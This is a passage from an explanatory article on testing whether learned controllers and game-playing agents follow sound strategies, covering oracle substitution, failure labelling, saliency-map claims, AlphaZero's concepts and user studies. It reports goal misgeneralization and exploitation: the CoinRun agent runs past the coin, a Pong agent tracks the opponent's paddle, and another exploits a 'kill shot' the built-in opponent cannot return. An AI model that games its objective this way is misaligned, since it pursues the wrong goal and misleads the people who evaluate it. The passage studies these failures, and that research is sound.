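$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{median change in the actions after erasing the target}}{\text{median change after drawing new noise}}.$$

The low level's sensitivity to the target was 0.6 percent. Adding four steps to the waypoint's duration gave 19 percent, and swapping the main camera image gave 281 percent. The low level relied mainly on the images and the instruction, somewhat on the timing, and hardly at all on the target.

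This seriously limits what a drawn strategy can reveal. The targets had almost no effect on the movement, and editing them would not have changed where the arm went. Yet the waypoints might still have formed a sensible path on a plot, and the robot might even have followed it, since both levels were responding to the same scene. HPL is less prone to this problem because its low level plans only towards the target sets.

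High sensitivity doesn't prove that the link is good either. In another version, Xie and colleagues fed the target directly into every layer of the low level. Sensitivity rose to 348 percent, but success fell to 15 percent. The low level followed the target so closely that it made too little use of the camera, and its response to a changed image fell to 27 percent of its original value.

Their final version limited the target's influence, added noise to it during training and sometimes hid it. It succeeded in 96.2 percent of runs, and erasing the targets now reduced success by 7.4 points. They trained each version only once, so part of the improvement from 91.0 to 96.2 percent could be luck. The effect of erasing the targets is better established, because they tested the same trained controller with and without targets from the same 500 starting states.

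The test takes little effort in simulation, and it makes sense to run it before oracle substitution. If erasing or swapping the subgoals makes no difference, the examiner should repair the link before assigning losses to the levels.

### Errors that appear later

A failure can become visible long after the mistake that caused it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, measured how much this delay matters when an AI coding agent has to find and repair the fault. The agent writes a program that combines skills such as locating an object, grasping it and planning a movement. The program runs in simulation, and the agent revises it after receiving a report.

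In the Tool Hanging task, a robot has to hang up a wrench by its ring. The researchers varied only how finely the report divided the run. They then tested the repaired programs on arrangements that the agent had not seen:

| Report | Tool Hanging | Gear Meshing | Syringe Packing | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result for the whole episode | 7% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| A result for each motion | 45% | 80% | 55% | 36% |
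| A result for each skill | 90% | 70% | 50% | 52% |

When the agent received only one result per episode, it kept changing the final reaching movement, because that was where the robot missed. The error was in an earlier estimate of the ring's position. Reports on each motion helped somewhat, but they left out perception, which involves no movement. Reports on each skill included the values that skill returned, so they showed the wrong estimate.

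More detail did not help with every task. In Syringe Packing, a badly packed syringe ends up outside the container or across its opening, so the mistake is obvious from the final state. Success was 90 percent with one result per episode but 50 percent with a result for each skill. The extra information may have distracted the agent from a simple fault, although few arrangements were tested.

Success also depended on how the report described positions. For Tool Hanging, it was 25 percent when the report gave positions and relations in the coordinates of the whole scene, 63 percent when it gave them relative to the objects, and 90 percent when it also marked the important parts of the objects. Chen and colleagues point out that the scene coordinates already contained the information the agent needed, but the agent often failed to work out the relations that would have revealed the error.

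The same kind of record makes a controller easier to examine. For the car, it would include the estimated speed and position, the forecast of the track, the chosen target, the planned path and the path driven. The examiner can compare each entry with the true value, starting from the beginning of the run. If the position estimate was already wrong by 20 centimetres before the bend, that error may have caused both a poor target and a crash, in which case neither the high nor the low level needs retraining.

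### Labelling failures

When nobody can replace a level, an examiner may have to watch the failed runs and label the cause of each. Wang and colleagues did this for their kitchen robot's 81 failures, looking for the earliest error from which the robot did not recover. They ignored an error if the robot completed the affected step within its next three replanning attempts. AI agents proposed labels from the recordings, and human reviewers checked them.

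They attributed 21.0 percent of the failures to planning, 25.9 percent to navigation and the robot's position, and 53.1 percent to manipulation. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of 30 randomly sampled failures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is high, but the reviewers had a detailed rule to follow, and any who saw the AI agents' suggestions first may have agreed more often as a result.

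Agreement on a label doesn't make the rule correct. Suppose a robot fails to grasp a cup and then carries its empty gripper to the shelf. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, this is a grasping failure because the missed grasp came first. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, use nearly the same case as an example of *state mismatch*, in which the robot continues as if an earlier step had worked. They count this as a failure of understanding, so two careful teams could blame different levels for the same recording.

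How the labels are added up can also change the result. Yu and Qiu calculate execution failures as the average of two categories, unstable grasps and repeated movements, and leave out imprecise placement. Suppose 100 failures consist of 30 state mismatches, 30 unstable grasps, 20 repeated movements and 20 imprecise placements. Their method gives 30 failures of understanding and 25 of execution. Adding the two execution categories instead of averaging them gives 50 execution failures, and including imprecise placement gives 70. Publishing the counts for the original categories avoids the problem.

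Automatic labels are more consistent, but they leave some failures unclassified. *PACE-Bench* (Ta and Le, 2026) divides a robot arm's task into stages such as approach, contact, grasp and placement, and labels each failure by the first required stage that is missing. Across the three policies tested, 27 of 155 failures did not fit any stage (14.5, 20.0 and 25.7 percent for the individual policies). Ta and Le have not compared their labels with human judgements, and they say the labels describe behaviour, not causes. A missing grasp, for instance, could come from a bad subgoal, a wrong position estimate or a weak grip.

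The best way to test a failure label is to make the repair it suggests. Wang and colleagues kept the learned low-level policy fixed and added example plans, a visual memory, a check on where the robot was standing and a correction to the gripper's position. Success rose from 19 to 47 percent, and on new runs from 18 to 49 percent. Much of the improvement was possible without retraining the low-level policy, even though more than half of the original labels were for manipulation failures, which might have suggested retraining it.

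### What the comparisons in HPL locate

Vallon and Borrelli also tested their controller with parts removed. Without the safe set, the model car failed within the first tenth of every test track. The controller still had the learned strategy, but its targets no longer excluded states from which the car could not recover. This suggests that the failure was in the link between the levels. The low level needs more than a region described by progress and distance from the centre line, even if that region is in the right place.

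The third experiment used the computer game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The full HPL controller had a mean score of 161, compared with 74 without the learned strategy and 28 for a standard predictive controller. The rest of HPL therefore added 46 points to the standard controller's score, and the learned strategy added another 87. These scores only show the effect of adding the strategy last. Testing the standard controller with the learned strategy alone would show whether the strategy helps as much without the other parts of HPL.

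These comparisons show which parts the controller needs, but not why the full controller still fails. If it eventually crashes the bird, we cannot tell from the scores whether it chose a bad target or missed a good one.

Oracle substitution could answer that question for the racing car. Vallon and Borrelli already had the fastest lap for each test circuit, and their low level can accept target regions from any source. An examiner could place regions of the usual size around points on the fastest lap and let the same low level drive. On the AE circuit, HPL was 2.5 seconds slower than the fastest lap. If the substituted targets cut that gap to 0.5 seconds, the high level would account for 2.0 seconds of it and the low level for the other 0.5. Substituting targets only on the long straights would also show whether the car's errors there came from the high level, before anyone trained the high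 level with a longer forecast.

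## When agreement hides a fault and disagreement is not one

A controller that matches the human strategy can still be faulty, and one that departs from it may have found a better strategy. Watching more runs under ordinary conditions won't expose the fault, because it appears only when conditions change. To tell whether a different strategy is better, we have to compare its results directly with those of the human strategy.

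### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agent reached it reliably, so it appeared to have learned to fetch the coin.

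The researchers then put the coin in random places the player could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Further experiments suggested that it had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall. The right-hand end of the level was a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the correct action in training but is not what the task is about. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from a capability failure, in which it gets stuck or dies.

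No number of ordinary levels could have exposed the fault. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" call for the same actions there, so any count of agreement gives both explanations the same score. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{right}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{coin})}{P(D\mid \text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})},$$

where $D$ stands for the recorded runs. If both explanations predict the recordings equally well, the fraction after the equals sign is 1, and the examiner's opinion stays where it started.

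Altered levels are far more informative, but they need a baseline. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similarly trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline that just cycled between running and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50 percent. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

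Suppose an agent that seeks coins would collect 95 percent of displaced coins, and an agent that only runs right would collect 55 percent. Collecting 12 coins in 20 altered levels would then be about 61,000 times more likely for the agent that only runs right. Even a million ordinary levels would not distinguish the two, because both agents would behave the same way in them.

More varied training can remove the shortcut. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of each level then found coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. In a maze task, an agent that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.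 The amount of variety that works for one task therefore does not reliably predict how much another needs, and the examiner should repeat the altered test after retraining.

### An opponent that gives away the ball

The Pong agent is a harder case because even a picture of what influenced it looked right. In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and a player scores by getting it past the other paddle. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good estimate of the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can learn to position their paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of by the ball.

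Such an agent plays like someone watching the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent's saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which a person would also look at. The highlight on the opponent's paddle raises no suspicion, since a good human player watches the opponent too.

The researchers exposed the shortcut by hiding the opponent or altering its movements, which made the agents play worse. In a version called LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This is a good test because a player who follows the ball has no reason to do worse. If anything, the game should be easier, since an opponent that has been standing still is more likely to be out of position for the return.

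Blüml and colleagues then built more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. In one, the cars no longer move. In another, the monkeys and coconuts that threaten a kangaroo are gone. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two, with the clearer drop in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

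The trained agents mostly got worse. Even those trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the methods that work from raw images, lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image coped well with colour changes, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed.

These results show that agents depend on details that people can do without. But for most of the games, they don't show which detail mattered, or even that the agent was using a shortcut. A road full of stationary cars is easier for a person, but the network was never trained on one and may fail because the scene is unfamiliar. A total score can't distinguish that failure from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Practice may also have inflated the human scores on the altered games, because everyone played those versions last. Tiredness would have lowered them, and Blüml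 and colleagues suspect it did in Ms. Pac-Man. The Pong result is more convincing than the average over all the games because the researchers had named a suspected cue and changed it.

### Changing the feature that the explanation names

The same approach works for other controllers. An explanation such as "the agent moves to meet the ball" is about a feature, here the ball's height. The examiner writes down what the controller should do when that feature changes, then changes it and holds everything else fixed. The examiner then repeats the test with the rival cue.

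| Change to a recorded moment in Pong | If the agent follows the ball | If the agent follows the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ball only | Its paddle goes higher | No change |
| Raise the opponent's paddle only | No change | Its paddle goes higher |
| Raise both | Its paddle goes higher | Its paddle goes higher |

Ordinary play consists mostly of moments like those in the last row, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations. An agent may also use both cues. If it does, the sizes of its responses in the other two rows show how much it relies on each.

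A driver would say that a model car brakes because a corner is coming. Suppose the track also narrows slightly before that corner, and the car's inputs include both the width and the curvature ahead. The examiner can move the corner a metre further on without moving the narrowing. If the driver is right, the braking point should also move a metre. If the car still brakes in the old place, the driver's explanation is wrong, even though it fit every lap on the original track.

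Holding everything else fixed is often difficult. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warn against *fat-hand* interventions, which change more than the examiner intended. Moving a game character, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Blurring a patch of the screen has a different problem, since it can produce an image the game would never display. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the underlying state of the game and letting the game draw the new image.

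A matched control helps when an intervention has an unavoidable side effect. Selder and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout and separately recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above. If both changes harm an agent's performance equally, the agent may be sensitive to any change of colour, and the result is little evidence about bricks in particular. When they tested which of two balls a Pong agent preferred, they also swapped the balls' colours to check whether the agent preferred the ball or its colour.

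Sometimes the human explanation is too vague. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the task was to find lines or yellow things, which the training had left open. An examiner who had written only "it finds the yellow line" could not have predicted which one the agent would choose.

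### Claims drawn from saliency maps

Researchers have often skipped this kind of test. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

One claim was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that this claim can't be refuted, because it is unclear what would count as not misunderstanding the diver. A testable version would be that the agent acts the same way when an enemy replaces the diver in the same position. They suggest writing every such claim in a standard form that states which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour results. They tested three claims of this form in versions of two Atari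 games whose state they could set directly.

The first concerned Breakout, where a bright patch on the saliency map over a gap in the bricks seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the patch should have stayed about as bright. Instead it faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The researchers measured the brightness of the map and not where the agent sent the ball, so the experiment discredits the map as evidence of aiming but does not show that the agent did not aim.

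In Amidar, a player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. In the agent's saliency maps, the score display was often as salient as the player's character, although a person would have no use for the score in deciding where to go. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, so the display did affect its play. But saliency followed nearly the same course under every change, and its small variations were only weakly correlated with the loss of reward (0.041 to 0.274). The maps correctly identified the score as important but did not show how the agent would respond to a different score.

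The third claim was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies, since enemies close to the player appeared more salient. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 for the five enemies. Atrey and colleagues conclude that there was no correlation, which is slightly too strong, because one enemy had a statistically clear correlation of −0.275 in the expected direction. But when they moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was only −0.028, so the experiment did not support the claim even for the enemy whose recorded frames did.

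### Human chess ideas in a self-taught program

Chess offers unusually good evidence about departures from human strategy, because players have recorded their games for centuries and the result of a game shows who played better. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays better than any person, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the result, while a search examines possible continuations.

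McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human ideas inside the network. For each idea they fitted a *linear probe*,

$$g(z_d) = w^\top z_d + b,$$

where $z_d$ is the network's activity at layer $d$, and the weights $w$ and constant $b$ are chosen so that $g$ predicts the idea's value in a position. The ideas included parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and 116 that the team programmed, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others.

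Many of the human chess ideas could be predicted accurately from the trained network, but much less well from the raw position or an untrained network. AlphaZero's evaluations also implied piece values close to those beginners learn. AlphaZero had learned much of human chess knowledge independently.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses an idea. AlphaZero's early layers contained information about *imbalance*, one of Stockfish's terms, but it had almost no weight when McGrath and colleagues used those terms to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. Stockfish's measure of threats matched the network's activity more closely at first, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger. Most of the patterns the researchers extracted from the later layers remained unexplained.

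*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drift in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the ideas may still be there in a form that their methods do not detect.

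Chess openings show that a disagreement with human strategy may not matter. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two of the networks gave about 90 percent of their preference to a knight move known as the Berlin defence. The other two gave almost as much to a pawn move, 3…a6. Many experts now consider the moves equally good, but for many years they thought the Berlin slightly worse. Anyone judging the networks by that older view would have wrongly faulted the two that preferred the Berlin. Training a controller several times can help identify such cases. If its preference changes between runs but its performance does not, the human and learned strategies are probably equally good alternatives.

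### Ideas that grandmasters had to learn

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented each idea as a direction $v$ in the network's activity, and found it by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose with an inferior one it had considered:

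$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{for every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the activity at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ is the activity in the inferior line. The direction $v$ therefore captures something the chosen line has more of. If the idea is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps the description simple by making most of the entries zero.

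This produces many directions, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues discarded the 97.6 percent that they could not teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They discarded 27.1 percent of those directions because AlphaZero's patterns did not give a consistently better reconstruction.

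In one of the surviving ideas, a good move can look like a wasted one. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero put it on g5, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated to e3. The detour lured the pawn to h6, which weakened the black king's defences and allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the resulting position with the pawn on h6 and lost if the pawn isn't there. Comparing only where the bishop ended up would miss the difference between the two plans.

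Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero. Their participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers never named or described the ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
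|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles across 13 ideas give a standard error of at least about 0.32 when calculated in the usual way. With an error of 0.32, the average gain would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, but a simple test that counts only rises and falls gives an 11 percent probability of a split at least this uneven by chance.

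The study also had no control group. Seeing any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves, regardless of the ideas in them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They used a suitable control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which was to train it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have given some grandmasters random positions too.

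A "correct" answer here means the move that AlphaZero chose, so the scores show that the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero. The evidence that its moves are good comes mainly from its strength as a player. Someone examining a new controller has no comparable record of strong performance to rely on.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly because it has different aims. It plays for the best result against perfect play, whereas a person may choose a move that will trouble an opponent who is tired or short of time. Human strategies for operating machines may also allow for human limits. For instance, a racing instructor's advice has to suit a driver with human reaction times.

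### Settling a disagreement by experiment

The model car that beat the Polish expert is a physical example of how departing from human strategy can help. Its tighter arc gained no time in the first five metres, so a comparison that ended there would have missed the advantage. The examiner therefore has to follow a disputed choice long enough to see its consequences. The result also compares only each driver's best clean lap, and the examiner needs many runs of both strategies to decide which is better in general.

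The human strategy has to be in a form that can control the machine. In a hierarchical controller, the examiner can turn it into subgoals for the same low-level controller that carries out the learned strategy. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from better steering rather than a better plan. Both strategies should start from the same states, including the same speeds and distances from the next bend.

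Using the same starting states also makes better use of the runs. These invented figures are for 200 starting states:

| | Human strategy finishes | Human strategy crashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned strategy finishes** | 150 | 22 |
| **Learned strategy crashes** | 8 | 20 |

The learned strategy finishes 172 times and the human one 158 times. If these were separate sets of runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. But the 170 starting states from which both finished or both crashed don't show which is better. Only the learned strategy finished from 22 of the other 30, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1.6 percent of the time. The eight starting states from which only the human strategy finished are worth examining, since they may all involve the same bend.

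The next step is to repeat the comparison with less grip, noisier sensors or a longer delay before each command takes effect. A strategy can be faster in perfect conditions because it leaves no room for error. Suppose a racing line saves two seconds a lap, and leaving the track is as bad as losing 20 seconds. The line is then worth taking only if it raises the chance of leaving the track by less than 10 percentage points per lap. In a competition where leaving the track voids the run, the acceptable risk may be much smaller.

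Even a consistent advantage can be an artefact of the simulator. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a Pong agent that perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen, which the built-in opponent could not return. The shot would look excellent however often an examiner compared it with a human strategy from the same starting states. It is excellent if the task is to beat that opponent, but to judge whether the agent plays Pong well, the examiner has to change the opponent. The researchers varied the opponent during training and report that the agent's skills became more robust.

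A machine's policy can exploit flaws in the simulated physics, just as a game-playing policy can exploit flaws in a built-in opponent. The examiner should check whether the policy's advantage remains in a second simulator or with a different tyre model, and whether it depends on forces that the real machine could not produce. A short trial on the real machine is better still, because it can reveal faults that the simulator misses. The two model-car policies did equally well in simulation, but one of them kept running over the boundary of the real track. AlphaZero did not have this problem because a computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, so its success gives only limited support for trusting an odd-looking strategy that a robot learned in simulation.

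### How much human intuition should count

The argument for using human intuition as a safety check is that it is independent of the reward and simulator used to train the controller. If the reward omits something important or the simulated tyres grip too well, the controller will learn from that error, and tests in the same simulator may repeat it. A driver who thinks the car is too close to the wall draws on experience of real cars and walls. Asking the driver also takes little effort compared with dealing with a crash.

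Human intuition can catch only the faults that show in the behavior a person watches. A person would have approved of both the CoinRun agent and the Pong agent, and would have become more confident after watching more ordinary games. Human approval therefore should not replace tests on altered versions of the games.

Checking a policy against human strategies may also penalise strategies that are better than human ones. If DeepMind had rejected every AlphaZero move that broke a familiar chess principle, it would have discarded some of the program's best ideas. World champions initially chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues gave them.

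But Schut and colleagues chose those puzzles because their ideas were unlikely to be familiar, so we can't infer from the low score how often an odd-looking move is a good one. The other studies here don't measure how often an odd-looking controller is right, either. Without that figure, it is hard to justify either rejecting every departure from human strategy or assuming it is sound.

While the tests are under way, it is better to decide what to do by how much harm a mistake would cause. A chess program can try a strange move in thousands of games, and a model car that tries a strange line risks only a broken bumper. For a full-sized car, it makes more sense to keep to the instructor's line until the learned one has done better from the same starting states, with reduced grip, and on a real track with plenty of run-off space.

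## How well people read the pictures

A correct picture of a strategy is of little use if people misread it, but researchers seldom check for this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du et al., 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

The existing studies measure different abilities. A reader may have to predict a controller's next action, name its goal, or find a fault in it, and someone who can do one may fail at another. For example, someone could predict that a model car will brake before the next corner without knowing which cue makes it brake. Vallon and Borrelli's claim depends mostly on finding faults, because the designer has to notice when a strategy is illogical.

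### Naming the goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player briefly eat the ghosts. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so its best strategy was to lose a life as quickly as possible.

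The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed them single moments from the games, each with an explanation of the agent's decision. For each moment, people chose which of four goals the agent had and said how confident they were. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing among the four goals would give an accuracy of 25 percent.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
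|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Only the videos helped with all four goals. With them, 44 people got at least three of the four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. For each of the other explanations, the number was between five and nine. The result for expected rewards comes mostly from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5 percent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30 percent.

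People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38 percent of those were correct, compared with 31 percent of the rest. Confidence was a somewhat better guide with the videos, but with the sentences about the next action, only 20.8 percent of the 48 "very confident" answers were correct. People also rated their understanding of the sentences (3.50 out of 5) and the videos (3.56) almost equally, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the videos. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies of agents with different rewards found the same overconfidence.

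The agent that tried to lose a life most resembles a real design error of the four, since a programmer could produce it by misplacing a minus sign. No sensible player would have its goal, so a comparison with human strategy ought to expose it. When people watched the videos, 45 percent of their answers were correct, 28 percent were that the agent was after energy pills and ghosts, and 21 percent were that it was trying to survive. The first mistake is understandable, because an agent may run towards a ghost either to eat it or to be caught. The second is more worrying, because survival is the opposite of the agent's goal.

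The sentences about the next action produced a similar pattern. Participants answered "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, though each was the correct answer to 100 questions. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive. Such a preference also makes people seem better at the task than they are. Participants correctly identified the survival agent 46.5 percent of the time, but they also gave that answer for about a third of the questions about the other agents.

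These figures probably understate what a careful examiner could do. Some participants said the survey confused them, and it had no attention checks after the introduction. Each question also covered a single moment. An examiner can watch whole games, where an agent that keeps running into ghosts might be easy to recognise.

How well people understand an agent depends considerably on what they watch. Huber and colleagues recruited 134 people online to judge three Pacman agents. One had the game's normal rewards, one earned rewards only for energy pills, and one had a large extra penalty for being caught. Participants saw clips that were either random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, with or without saliency maps. They picked which of two agents they would want to play for them, and named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. The object score adds points for correct objects and subtracts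 points for wrong ones.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Better agent picked | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw only random clips picked the better agent slightly more often than chance. Choosing the clips well raised both scores, but adding saliency maps to those clips changed almost nothing. The maps may have helped people describe the strategies in their own words. The average score for those descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13, but that difference could be due to chance.

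In pilot tests, participants also misread the maps of an agent that had not yet learned which areas mattered. Its attention was spread over many areas, and they thought the agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues tried replacing full recordings with a graph of the main states in each run. In their pilot study, nine people with a computer science background matched an animation of a game to one of six runs, shown either as graphs or as complete animations. Accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the two formats, but most participants called the graphs more useful than the animations alone. The researchers take the similar accuracy as a sign that the graphs keep the important information. However, with only nine answers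 per game for each format, they could easily have missed a large difference. Matching an animation to a run also takes less understanding than naming a goal.

### Finding a fault

Saliency maps did better in an earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained two Breakout agents to copy an expert agent. For one, a few pixels at the top of the screen encoded the expert's most likely move, so the agent could use this hint instead of following the ball. For the other, the same pixels were random. Both agents played at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them.

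They then asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy. The students first watched ordinary videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps added.

| Answer | Videos alone | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without useful hints (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 students also said that the agent with hints relied mainly on the hint pixels, which is good evidence that they had found the fault itself.

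The improvement may be partly due to the design of the study. Every student saw the ordinary videos first, and no group saw them twice without the maps. Asking people the same question again after showing them new information may encourage them to change their answer. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the robust agent.

This result is compatible with the poor performance of saliency maps in Ms. Pacman, because the tasks were very different. The Breakout hints were in a part of the screen that no player would need to look at, so a bright patch there was suspicious in itself. The four Ms. Pacman goals involve the same few objects. An agent has to keep track of the ghosts whether it avoids them or seeks them, so a bright ghost fits either goal. The students also compared two agents over whole videos, whereas the online participants judged one agent at one moment and had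 four goals to choose from.

Saliency maps are therefore most likely to expose a fault when the controller relies on something a person would ignore. The fault in the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle would be harder to notice, because a person would watch the paddle too. In Ms. Pacman, the most common answer people gave using saliency maps was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues explain that the maps mislead people when the network relies on features that people don't associate with the goal.

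Giving readers a procedure may help as much as giving them a better picture. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapts the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised to assess human decisions. A facilitator explains the task and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator and the reader go over what was supposed to happen, and the reader then describes what did happen, suggests why, and records what they have learned. At the end, the reader draws general lessons from the decisions.

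Khanna and colleagues tested this review procedure with people who knew real-time strategy games, using an AI that plays a version of StarCraft II. Everyone could use the game and a full explanation of the AI's reasoning, but only some followed the review. Those who did found more of the bugs, and fewer of their reports were mistaken. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. Both groups had the same explanation, so the advantage came from how the review led people to use it.

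The bugs in this experiment were errors in the AI's reasoning that the explanation made visible. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) gives the example of an AI predicting that its base's health will increase, which the game's rules do not allow. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise this error, but a poor strategy that breaks no rule would be harder to spot.

Tabatabai and colleagues also point out that participants in the earlier studies reviewed decisions the researchers already knew to be faulty. A real examiner has to choose which of many decisions to review. Their version of the procedure therefore starts with charts of the whole game, but they illustrate it with an imaginary user and do not measure how well it works.

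### Predicting the next action

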